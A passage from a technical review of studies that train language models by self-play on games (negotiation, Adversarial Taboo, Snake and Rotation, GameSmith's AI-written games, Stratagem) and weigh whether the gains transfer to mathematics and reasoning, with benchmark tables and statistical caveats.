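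They also measured where the gains came from. At the original learning rate, the buyer's loss equalled 88 per cent of the 12-billion-parameter seller's gain and 93 per cent of the largest seller's, so these sellers had mainly learned to claim value. At three times that rate, the figures were 55 and 48 per cent, and the combined value to both parties rose. The game and the reward were the same, so the payoff rule alone did not determine whether a model learned to compete for value or create it. Here too, the main experiments measure only negotiation.

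### Evidence of transfer to mathematics

There is very little evidence on whether training on mixed-motive negotiation improves mathematical reasoning. The SPIRAL model trained on Simple Negotiation gained 6 to 7 points on the eight-test average, but its training was zero-sum. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on six negotiation and coordination tasks and found that skills transferred between them, but these tasks are much more similar to each other than to mathematics.

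The main positive result comes from *MARO* (2026), which trains models in simulated social situations and reports gains in mathematical reasoning and instruction following. It divides credit for a final success or failure among individual actions and balances the weight given to different roles. The situations it aims to cover include both negotiation and competition, so the gains alone do not show that mixed-motive payoffs were the cause. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (November 2026) reviewed self-play methods that had strengthened reasoning and cited SPIRAL, MARSHAL and a competitive word game, none of which trains on mixed-motive rewards.

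Researchers could test this directly with Deal or No Deal by training the same base model with λ at −1, 0 and 1, repeating each run several times and comparing the results on mathematics. They would first need a model that can complete the game. Liao and colleagues tried two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, and neither reached enough deals in the first round to learn from them.

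## A word game with an opponent and arcade games without one

Every game so far has had at least two players, so the results cannot show whether a model needs an opponent or a partner. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained models on a word game with an opponent and compared it with two word games without one. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model on arcade-style puzzles without an opponent.

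### Adversarial Taboo

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a target word and tries to get the defender to say it by accident, without saying it themselves. The defender can guess the word once, using a fixed phrase, and wins if the guess is right or loses if it is wrong. If the defender neither says the word nor guesses within the turn limit (five in self-play), the game is a draw. The game is zero-sum, has hidden information, and consists of ordinary conversation.

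In one recorded game, the target word is "momentum". The attacker asks which property of a ball keeps it moving in the same direction, and the defender loses by answering "momentum". But if the clues reveal too much, the defender can guess the word and win. In another game, the defender guesses "panda" and wins after three rounds of hints about a black-and-white animal from China.

Cheng and colleagues trained two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither could follow the rules reliably, so GPT-4 first played against itself on 30,000 common words, and the models learned to imitate the winners. In the self-play stage, a frozen copy of each model played one game for each of 50,000 words, and the model then trained on the recorded games. They repeated this stage three times and called the method SPAG. SPIRAL, by contrast, generates new games after every update.

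Training uses only the winner's text, because negative advantages made it unstable. A win is worth 1, spread over the winner's turns so that each turn gets 0.8 times as much as the next. In a three-turn game, the shares are about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. The recorded text comes from the frozen copy, so the objective weights each turn's advantage *A*ₜ by how much more likely that text has become since:

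Σₜ *A*ₜ π(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_old(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

Each round also includes examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, to preserve the model's general abilities.

### Gains from the word game

The eight tests cover logic, science, common sense and dialogue, and none is devoted to mathematics. Cheng and colleagues summarise the scores with their geometric mean, the eighth root of their product.

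| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA gains 3.4 points in total and Baichuan gains 2.5, but more than half of each gain comes from training on GPT-4's games and the Alpaca examples. Three rounds of self-play add 1.4 points for LLaMA and about 1 for Baichuan, compared with imitation followed by Alpaca. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 0.4 points, so both differences are probably real for these models, although each model trained only once.

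This gain probably has little to do with longer reasoning traces. The players write only the lines they speak, and these became shorter during training. Most of the tests are multiple choice, and the usual software scores them by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option, so the model writes nothing. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, does require a written answer. LLaMA gained 2.5 points on it from the whole procedure, but 6.3 points when Cheng and colleagues skipped this training and prompted the model to reason step by step.

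### Word games without an opponent

Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on 20 Questions and Guess-My-City to test whether the opponent matters. In these games, one player thinks of an object or a city, and the other asks questions to identify it. After imitation and one round of self-play, the models averaged 47.79 and 48.78, slightly below the starting model and 3 to 4 points below the model trained on Taboo for one round. Cheng and colleagues conclude that adversarial games work better.

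However, the games also differ in vocabulary. The word list for 20 Questions has 168 everyday objects, and Guess-My-City covers only cities. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor result of Guess-My-City to this narrow range of topics. The two games also supplied 10,000 self-play records each, while Taboo supplied one game for each of up to 50,000 words.

Imitating GPT-4's games of 20 Questions lowered the average score to 46.43 before self-play began. Self-play then raised it by 1.4 points, almost as much as the first round of Taboo did (1.5 points). Most of the remaining gap with the starting model comes from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Without MMLU, the 20 Questions model averages 49.4 and the starting model 49.7. MMLU scores were erratic here. One pass through Alpaca lowered LLaMA's score by more than 10 points, and a second pass restored most of the loss.

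A fairer comparison would keep the 50,000 words and reward both players when the defender guesses correctly. This resembles the original party game Taboo, in which a player tries to get teammates to say a word that the player can't use.

### Helpful and misleading critics

One later study does change the other player's interests while keeping the content the same. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a model solves a mathematics problem and then hears from a critic. A helpful critic points out the mistake if the answer is wrong, and a misleading critic invents one if it is right. The solver does not know which critic it faces and has to decide whether to change its answer. The solver and the helpful critic both gain if the solver ends with the right answer, whereas the misleading critic gains if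 the solver abandons a right answer.

The game uses mathematics problems, so it does not test transfer. It does allow a comparison between an opponent and a partner, which Wang and colleagues made with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of seven measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 49.4 | 42.5 |
| Own correct solutions, no critic | 87.2 | 50.8 | 43.4 |
| Misleading critic only | 86.2 | 50.9 | 43.9 |
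| Helpful critic only | 84.9 | 51.1 | 44.1 |
| Both critics | 86.8 | 51.7 | 45.5 |

The other five measures cover finding errors, correcting one's own answers and solving hard problems with long reasoning. Training with only an opponent as critic gives almost the same average as training with only a partner, and neither clearly beats training without a critic at solving problems. Combining the two does best overall. The solver then has to check its work, whereas with only one kind of critic it can learn to reject all criticism or to accept all of it.

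### Snake and Rotation

Xie and colleagues used games with no opponent. Their method, ViGaL (Visual Game Learning), trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text.

Their version of Snake has two snakes on a 10×10 board, but the model never plays against the second one during training. Xie and colleagues collected 36,000 positions from games in which a small separate program played both snakes. The model receives a picture of the position and the coordinates. It has to name the best move, defined as the one that safely approaches the nearest apple, and list every move that would make its snake crash. In Rotation, the model sees two pictures of an object and decides whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

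In both puzzles, a correct answer receives a reward of 1, and correct formatting adds 0.1. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If three of four answers are right and all are well formatted, the formatting rewards cancel, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1. The reward follows each decision immediately, whereas in SPIRAL a good move can receive a negative reward because of a later mistake.

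| Training | Visual mathematics | Geometry | CLEVR+ | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 45.9 |
| Both | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 | 47.7 |

The visual mathematics score is the average of three tests, MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision. CLEVR+ consists of arithmetic questions about pictures of blocks. The joint model's 2.9-point gain in visual mathematics is several times the standard error, which is between 0.6 and 0.8 points. The joint model matches MM-Eureka, which another group trained on mathematics problems from the same starting point and which averages 50.1. When Xie and colleagues trained their joint model on those problems too, it reached 51.8.

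The much larger gains on geometry and CLEVR+ are harder to interpret. Six models that other groups had trained on reasoning data also gained 10 to 29 points on CLEVR+, so it seems that many kinds of training fix whatever held the starting model back. MM-Eureka scored 53.1 on one geometry test and 3.8 on a second, although its training included geometry. A score that low suggests that it gave answers in the wrong format, which could also have affected other models' scores on the second test.

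### Controls for Snake

Xie and colleagues varied the Snake training in several ways:

| Snake training | Visual mathematics | Geometry | CLEVR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Standard | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Text without pictures | 48.5 | 50.3 | 80.1 |
| No reasoning hints in the prompt | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

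The model trained with random labels on the same positions, and with the same reward for formatting, gained almost nothing outside geometry. Most of the benefit therefore depends on rewarding good moves. Training without images still produces about half of the gain on mathematics and geometry and nine tenths of the gain on CLEVR+, so better visual perception cannot explain all of the benefit.

The gain in visual mathematics from Snake depends largely on hints in the prompt, not on play alone. The standard prompt includes an instruction to find the nearest apple by Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps. Without such hints, the gain shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.3, which is within the margin of error. The Rotation prompts go further, describing rotation matrices, symmetry axes and polar coordinates, but three of their five hints contain errors. One describes moving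 a point from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) as a clockwise turn, although it is counterclockwise. The hints may therefore help mainly by encouraging longer, more quantitative reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that replies to Snake positions were longer with the hints.

Imitating Snake records lowered the mathematics score by almost 10 points, whereas imitation helped in SPIRAL. SPIRAL's records included a stronger model's written reasoning, while the Snake records probably contained only the right moves, which would teach a model to answer without thinking first.

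### Gains by branch of mathematics

MathVerse sorts its problems by branch, which allows the kind of test that SPIRAL lacks. The Snake model did better than the Rotation model on expressions and coordinates, and the Rotation model did better on angles and lengths. Xie and colleagues think these strengths match Snake's grid and Rotation's turning objects. One model being better overall cannot explain the pattern, since each leads in some branches.

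Chance might explain which model leads in which branch of mathematics. The part of MathVerse that Xie and colleagues used has 788 distinct problems, each in five versions, across twelve branches, or about 66 problems per branch. The standard error for a branch is about 3 points if the versions count as independent questions and about 6 if a model gets all versions of a problem right or wrong together. Two equally good models would also each lead in about half of the branches. Xie and colleagues had described Snake as a game of strategic decisions, and they offered the link to coordinates as an explanation of the results.

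The scores on whole tests provide better statistical evidence that content matters. Rotation leads Snake by 2.9 points on geometry but trails it by 1.9 on CLEVR+. These gaps add up to 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 if the correlation between the two models' results is one half. Both puzzles use the same reward for correct answers, so the reward cannot explain the difference, although variation between training runs could. Snake's lead on CLEVR+ is surprising because the test's pictures show three-dimensional scenes, which should have favoured Rotation over a flat grid.

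Even if the differences by branch are real, they may come from the prompts. The Snake prompt defines a coordinate system, and the Rotation hints explain how to measure angles. Training on both puzzles with the same neutral prompt and comparing the branches again would separate the effect of the games from the effect of the instructions.

*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) found a similar pattern with text puzzles. Training on cryptarithms, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum, helped with algebra and number theory. Training on nonograms, in which numbers at the edge of a grid determine which cells to fill, helped with geometry and topology. Training on all the puzzles gave the largest average gain, 8.2 per cent, mostly on problems of medium difficulty. Cryptarithms already contain arithmetic, so they are much closer to number theory than poker or Snake are.

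### What an opponent contributes

ViGaL and *LogicPuzzleRL* show that a model can improve at mathematics without an opponent. This is further evidence that SPIRAL's fixed opponents failed because they were too hard to beat at first, not because only an improving opponent can teach reasoning. Xie and colleagues kept their puzzles manageable by limiting snakes to between one and five squares long. Without this limit, the Snake model's geometry score was 3.2 points lower.

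Playing against an opponent may still help. In *Vision-Zero*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model as ViGaL on a game in which four players see a picture and a fifth, the spy, sees a blank one. Each player gives two clues, and the four then vote on who the spy is. On six visual reasoning tests, the starting model averages 41.1, ViGaL's joint model 43.0 and a model trained on the spy game 44.3.

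The spy game combines two kinds of training, though. Giving clues is zero-sum self-play, while voting has a known right answer, as in Snake. On LogicVista, a test of visual logic, a model trained only on giving clues scored 2 points lower than one trained on both, and a model trained only on voting scored 1 point lower. With 448 questions, the test has a standard error of more than 2 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that the competitive part produced most of the improvement.

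The same group trained the model on Gobang, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The spy game raised the MathVision score by about 3 points, but Gobang did not produce a comparable gain. Both games pit players with opposed interests against each other, so that alone is not enough for transfer. SPIRAL's gain from tic-tac-toe, which is closely related to Gobang, suggests that the outcome also depends on the model and the tests.

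Because of these differences, Snake and Taboo can't be ranked against the games in SPIRAL by the size of their gains. SPAG started from older base models, trained them to imitate GPT-4 and did not test mathematics separately. ViGaL started from a model that already followed instructions, and it used pictures, hints and a known answer for every decision. Its gain of 1.7 points from Snake is similar to the 1 to 2 points that text models in SPIRAL that already followed instructions gained, even from three games together. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6 to 9 points from single games in SPIRAL.

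## GameSmith: many invented zero-sum games

The experiments so far each used a handful of games, so they cannot show what happens when a model learns from dozens. Li and colleagues built GameSmith to test this. An AI writes the games. The main comparison changes only the games and keeps the model, its teacher and the amount of training text the same. Every game is zero-sum, so the results are evidence about the variety and content of games, but not about whether players should compete or cooperate.

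### Games written inside templates

Each game starts from one of three templates, one for each game in SPIRAL. A template is a program with a few gaps, which an AI fills with short functions that define the particular game. The fixed part of the program deals the cards or goods, controls what each player sees, reads the moves and assigns the rewards.

| Template | Original game | What the AI writes | New games | Example |
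|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid placement | Tic-tac-toe | Legal squares, effect of a move, winning condition | 13 | Trap an opposing stone between two of your own to capture it |
| Betting | Kuhn poker | Strength of a hand | 9 | The hand with the higher median card wins |
| Negotiation | Simple Negotiation | Value of a stock of goods, trades on offer | 4 | Each complete set of goods earns a bonus |

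In the negotiation template, players choose trades from a menu instead of talking, and the player whose stock gains more value wins.

OpenAI's GPT-5 writes each game in two roles. As designer, it describes a new game in words, and then as engineer, it turns the description into code. It gets up to five attempts at the code and sees the error messages from each failed attempt. It cannot change the fixed part, so a mistake in its code can produce the wrong winner but cannot break the reward system.

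Other groups have given the AI more freedom to design tasks, and one has given it none. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model write whole two-player games as tests for other models. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with SPIRAL, a model writes complete training tasks in free-form code and earns rewards for tasks that it solves much better with a hint than without one. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built the 400 puzzle generators in *RLVE* by hand, because they found it hard to keep AI-written ones unambiguous and reliable.

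### One game from the betting template

In Modular Sum Showdown, each player adds up their cards and divides the total by a fixed number *M*, and the higher remainder wins. The game-specific code is little more than one line for this calculation and a text explaining the rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deck has seven cards numbered 0 to 6, each player gets two, *M* is 5 and the stakes are the same as in Kuhn poker. High cards are no longer an advantage. A player with 5 and 6 has a sum of 11 and a remainder of 1, so they lose to a player with 1 and 2, whose remainder is 3.

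A player with 3 and 4 has a remainder of 2. The opponent holds one of the ten pairs that the cards 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 can form. Five of these pairs have a lower remainder, three tie and two have a higher one. If the opponent bets only with the two better hands, calling loses two chips and folding loses one, so the player should fold. If the opponent also bluffs with its worst hand, 0 and 5, the player wins one call in three. Calling then loses (2 + 2 − 2)/3 = 2/3 of a chip on average, which is better than folding.

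The new game requires the same reasoning about bluffs as holding the queen in Kuhn poker, but the player must also list the opponent's possible hands and calculate their remainders.

### Checking the games

Most of the checks run two copies of a game from the same random seed, with the same moves, and compare them. If the copies differ only in how they label the cards, the outcome must be the same. If they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, the player must see the same text until the showdown. Another check has two simple programs play the game, each maximising its own score. This check rejected a negotiation game in which the programs averaged only 0.23 trades per game.

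These tests cannot check whether the code matches the description, so a second model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version from the description alone. Both versions are then run on the same moves from 60 seeds, and the game is rejected if any rewards differ. In Modular Sum Showdown, for example, one program might number the cards from 0 and the other from 1. In the first, 3 and 4 lose to 1 and 2. In the second, the same cards count as 4 and 5 against 2 and 3, so the remainders are 4 and 0 and the winner changes.

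Li and colleagues tested the checks on 30 versions of the three original games in which they had planted faults, and the checks caught all 30. Only the second implementation caught code that reversed winner and loser. They also compared ten of the new games with their descriptions by hand. One game rounded its scores although its description did not call for rounding, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. The rewards therefore seem reliable.

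It is less clear how Li and colleagues chose the final set. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 75 passed the replay tests, but only 26 entered the collection. The later rejections they list account for about five of the other 49.

Adding the three originals gives 29 game families, each made up of a game and its variants. Of the 336 variants, 173 change only the notation, 86 change a rule (such as forbidding the centre square on the first move) and 77 change the size.

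### Imitation, then self-play

In the first stage, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves. This is distillation, like the imitation control in SPIRAL. In the second stage, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from wins and losses.

The second stage needs a new advantage baseline. Liu and colleagues keep a running average for each game and role, which works with only three games. With hundreds of variants, a model plays each one only a few times. If the average starts at zero and each new result gets 5 per cent of the weight, after five plays of a variant the average has moved only 23 per cent of the way to its true value.

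Li and colleagues' replacement, CRAB, combines two estimates of how well a player should do from a given seat. One is the average result of the other recent plays of the same game from that seat. The other is a forecast based on the game's features. It adds up a weight for each rule setting, each size setting and the seat, and it learns these weights from earlier results across all the games. The baseline is

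*b* = (*ny* + κ*m*) / (*n* + κ),

where *y* is the average of the *n* other plays, *m* is the forecast and κ sets how much the forecast counts. The model normally plays each sampled variant five times per update, so *n* is 4. With κ also set to 4, the two estimates get equal weight.

Suppose the first player wins three of five plays and loses two, and the forecast is +0.3. For one of the wins, the other four results average zero, so the baseline is 0.15 and the advantage is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. For one of the losses, the others average 0.5, so the baseline is 0.4 and the advantage is −1.4.

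CRAB then subtracts half the estimated value of the position before the move, on a scale from −1 to 1, from each move's advantage. Winning from a bad position therefore counts for more: the winner's advantage falls from 0.85 to 0.55 in a position worth +0.6 but rises to 1.15 in one worth −0.6. In the betting games, the estimate is based on the chance of beating a random hand and the current lead in chips.

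Combining the average of the other plays with the forecast makes the baseline more accurate. Using a fixed copy of the model, Li and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.240 for the average alone, 0.129 for the forecast alone and 0.096 for the combination. These errors are small compared with the variance of individual results, which is about 0.92. By their formula, the variance of an update is roughly proportional to the sum of that variance and the baseline's error, so the combination lowers the update's variance by 12 per cent compared with the average alone and by only 3 per cent compared with the forecast alone.

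### Results at a matched budget

Five of the 13 tests are in mathematics, and SPIRAL used all five in some form. Two others, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, test knowledge. The remaining six come from BIG-Bench Hard and involve logic, spatial reasoning or keeping track of changes. The table shows average scores after imitation. Each source provided the same amount of training text, except the one without reasoning.

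| Model | Start | Moves without reasoning | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | Invented games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

The collection of invented games also includes SPIRAL's three games. Training on the full collection beats training on those three alone for all four models, by 1.9 to 5.2 points. Each score averages four attempts per question, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.6 points. Each model was trained only once on each source, but the same ranking on all four models is unlikely to be luck.

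The invented games have only a small advantage over the other sources. Qwen3-4B-Base gains 17.0 points from the invented games, 15.1 from SPIRAL's three games and 15.3 from problems that aren't games, so about nine tenths of the gain doesn't depend on having many games, or any games.

The moves-without-reasoning control, which uses the same 8,208 records as the invented games but with the reasoning deleted, shows how much the written reasoning matters. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base began 99.9 per cent of its replies with the answer, up from 1 per cent before. The three larger models often wrapped their answers in square brackets, as if they were moves in a game. The training taught the models to skip their reasoning, so their low scores don't measure what good moves alone can teach.

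For the non-game control, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Qwen3-32B's solutions to problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics, keeping only the correct ones. Mathematics made up 43 per cent of the collection, yet Qwen3-4B-Base scored lower on the mathematics tests after this training (40.6) than after the invented games (45.7). One possible reason is that keeping only correct solutions favours easier problems.

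Mistral-Nemo was the exception among the four models. Training it on non-game problems beat training it on the invented games by 5.8 points, a larger margin than the games' lead on any of the other three models. SPIRAL's games left it slightly worse than before. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 32.2 to 20.1 with the invented games. Its MATH-500 score rose from 40.0 to 50.1 with the non-game problems but fell to 38.8 with the invented games. The advantage of games over ordinary problems therefore depends on the model.

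In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small advantage using reinforcement learning and games without an opponent. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. The model scored 63.5 per cent after training on games, 62.3 after mathematics and 59.0 after programming, up from 56.0 before training. The difference between games and mathematics is statistically significant, but Reasoning Gym includes games, and the results on separate mathematics and programming tests were inconclusive.

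Much of the gain comes from imitating written reasoning, and Qwen3-32B's general style may contribute, but a small model can also improve at mathematics without copying a larger language model. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the searches of a board-game program, which chooses moves by looking ahead. Software turns these searches into text that compares a move with an alternative and the opponent's likely reply. Training on this text raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. This gain of 12.5 points is close to the 13.2 that Li and colleagues found on their five tests.

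### What self-play adds

| Model | SPIRAL's games, SPIRAL's baseline | Invented games, SPIRAL's baseline | Invented games, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 60.6 → 62.5 | 62.5 → 62.7 | 62.5 → 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.4 → 68.8 | 70.3 → 72.0 | 70.3 → 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 42.7 → 42.9 | 47.9 → 47.3 | 47.9 → 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 62.7 → 63.8 | 65.1 → 64.9 | 65.1 → 65.4 |

Self-play with CRAB adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points, far less than imitation does on most models. These gains are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues tested seven checkpoints from each run and report a selected one, whereas the imitation scores come from the end of training. If all seven checkpoints were equally good, random variation in their answers would make the best one look about 0.4 points better than it is, which is enough to explain the gain on GLM-4-9B.

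Variation between runs is larger. Li and colleagues ran CRAB on Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once with κ fixed and once with κ estimated during training. The baseline was almost equally accurate in both runs, but the test scores differed by 1.6 points after 20 updates, 1.7 after 40 and 0.1 after 60. CRAB probably works better than SPIRAL's baseline with many games, because it leads on all four models, and again on all four when the model plays each variant only once per update. Its 2.2-point lead on Qwen3-4B-Base would be weak evidence by itself.

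With only one play per update, CRAB has no other plays to average and relies on the forecast and the value of the position. Its scores stay within 0.3 points of those in the table, so the averaging contributes little, as the small reduction in variance suggested. Li and colleagues did not test the forecast and the position values separately, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

Having many games also makes draws less frequent in self-play. During training on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from about 10 per cent to between 25 and 31 per cent. With the invented games and CRAB, it was between 5 and 14 per cent at the end of training. If good play by both sides always leads to a draw, as in tic-tac-toe, the model learns little from further matches.

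### The number of game families

To test whether variety helps, Li and colleagues kept the number of game records fixed and changed how many families they came from. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average to 59.1 with four families and 63.5 with 23, with each figure averaged over three different selections of families. When they instead used all 29 families and changed the number of records, the average rose from 57.0 to 62.3 at about 1,000 records and then levelled off, though more families still helped beyond that point.

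However, four invented families did worse than SPIRAL's three games, which scored 60.6. Invented games are therefore no better individually than hand-written ones, and their advantage comes from their number.

The mix of templates may explain part of this. SPIRAL's games include one from each of the three templates, but a small selection of families may leave one out. If Li and colleagues drew the families at random from the 26 new games, 36 per cent of selections of four would include all three templates, compared with 78 per cent of selections of eight. The largest improvement came between four and eight families, which is also where the chance of including all three templates rises most. A model might therefore benefit mainly from seeing all three kinds of game. Selecting families so that every set includes all three would test this.

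Zeng and colleagues provide independent evidence that variety helps. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 types of single-player puzzle, using the same training procedure, and tested them on 50 other types. Each increase in the number of types improved the scores of all four models. One puzzle type can generate unlimited problems, so a lack of examples cannot explain the difference. However, the test puzzles came from the same collection as the training puzzles, so this transfer is less demanding than transfer from games to mathematics.

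### Gains by type of ability

The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base's scores changed after imitation.

| Ability | Start | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | Invented games | Gain from invented games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 54.9 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 83.4 | +28.5 |
| Spatial reasoning and state tracking | 59.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 78.4 | +18.9 |
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 45.7 | +13.2 |
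| Knowledge | 42.9 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 | +6.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models improve most at the abilities the games exercise most, deduction and tracking a changing position. But training on non-game problems produces the same order of gains: 29.2 points in logic, 20.9 in state tracking, 8.1 in mathematics and 4.5 in knowledge. Mathematics came third even though it was the largest part of that training. The order therefore seems to depend more on the tests than on the games.

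Scores on some of the tests were easy to raise. On a task of tracking swapped objects, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 51.1 to 89.5 per cent after imitation training on the invented games, and the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 74.2 to 87.4. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at following swaps, so it probably lost points at first because of the way it answered.

### Arithmetic as an explanation for the mathematics gain

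The invented games beat SPIRAL's games by 6.1 points in mathematics on Qwen3-4B-Base but not in logic or state tracking. Li and colleagues attribute the mathematics gain to arithmetic in the games. Many of the new betting and negotiation games score hands or goods with sums, remainders and bonuses, so the teacher's reasoning contains more calculation. Like the proposed link between Kuhn poker and probability, this explanation is based on the games' content.

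The other models do not show the same pattern. The table gives the lead of the invented games over SPIRAL's, in points.

| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Logic | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +6.1 | +1.3 | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +1.1 | +1.5 | +4.6 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | +4.9 | +5.0 | +3.8 | +7.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | +1.8 | +1.9 | +2.2 | +3.8 |

The invented games' lead is largest in mathematics on only one of the four models. The individual tests also show no sign of a special benefit for calculation. Minerva Math consists of quantitative science problems, where practice at calculation should help. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the invented games lead by only 2.0 points on this test, compared with 7.9 on OlympiadBench. On Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B, they trail SPIRAL's games on Minerva Math by 2.8 and 0.9 points. These differences are close to the margin of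 error.

SPIRAL's games already contain arithmetic. In Simple Negotiation, players multiply quantities by values and add up the results. But half of GameSmith's games are grid games, most of which need little more than counting.

Training models on one template at a time would test the explanation, but Li and colleagues did not do this. They break down results by template only for win rates on game variants that the models had not trained on. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model that imitated the invented games won more often than the one that imitated SPIRAL's games, by 24 percentage points on grid games, 11 on negotiation and 6 on betting. The largest improvement in play was in the template with the least arithmetic, but these win rates do not show which template helped with mathematics.

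The betting template would allow a well-controlled experiment, because its games differ only in how they rank hands. One group of games could rank hands by order alone, as the median game does, and another by sums or remainders, with the same payoffs, hidden cards and betting in both. If calculating in the reasoning traces makes models better at mathematics, those trained on the second group should improve more.

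## Changing the training signal instead of the type of game

Ordinary self-play rewards the reasoning that led to a win, even if it wouldn't help with other tasks. Two methods from 2026 still use simple competitive games but change what the model learns from them. Their effects can be compared with the effects of changing the game.

### Stratagem's two barriers to transfer

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games but also have GPT-4 score the reasoning. They argue that two features of games limit transfer.

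One problem is domain specificity, which means that some of what a player learns applies only to the game. Learning that a king beats a queen doesn't help with algebra, but learning to list the cases and compute expected values does, and a reward for winning does not distinguish between the two.

The other is contextual stasis, meaning that the rules and setting of a game stay the same throughout, so a player can win while repeating the same shallow remark every turn. In a mathematics problem, each intermediate result changes what remains to be solved. This contrast is less convincing, since every move in tic-tac-toe also changes the problem, and the rules of algebra are as fixed as those of poker.

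For domain specificity, GPT-4 rates how abstract the reasoning is (α), how clearly structured (σ) and how far it relies on general principles (ρ), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. For contextual stasis, it rates whether the reasoning deepens over the game (*d*), adapts to events (*a*) and builds on earlier conclusions (*c*), each as −1, 0 or 1. The scores combine as

φ = 0.35α + 0.35σ + 0.30ρ

ψ = 0.35*d* + 0.25*a* + 0.40*c*

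and the usual advantage *A* becomes

*A*φ + βψ, with β = 0.2.

Suppose a player loses, with an advantage of −1. Its reasoning is abstract (α = 1) and partly structured (σ = 0.5) but cites no principles (ρ = 0), so φ = 0.525. The reasoning deepens and stays coherent but doesn't adapt, so ψ = 0.75. The new advantage is −0.525 + 0.15 = −0.375, a much smaller penalty than −1. If φ were zero, the advantage would be +0.15, and training would make the losing player's text more likely.

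Multiplying by φ strengthens the reward for winning with abstract reasoning and the penalty for losing with it equally. If abstract reasoning leads to wins no more often than other reasoning, these effects cancel and φ doesn't make it more common. If it does lead to more wins, SPIRAL's plain reward already reinforces it. ψ rewards a style of reasoning directly, whatever the result of the game. The scoring prompt also includes instructions for GPT-4 to give −1 for empty reasoning and to lean towards negative scores for very short reasoning. This guards against the collapse of reasoning traces that Liu and colleagues saw without separate baselines.

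### Gains over SPIRAL

The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL using its published code. The last column shows the results Liu and colleagues reported in June 2025 for the same three games, from the same starting scores. The code test is HumanEval.

| Tests | Start | SPIRAL, run again | Stratagem | SPIRAL, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (six tests) | 31.1 | 35.0 | 41.8 | 40.7 |
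| General reasoning (two tests) | 38.9 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics and general reasoning (eight tests) | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
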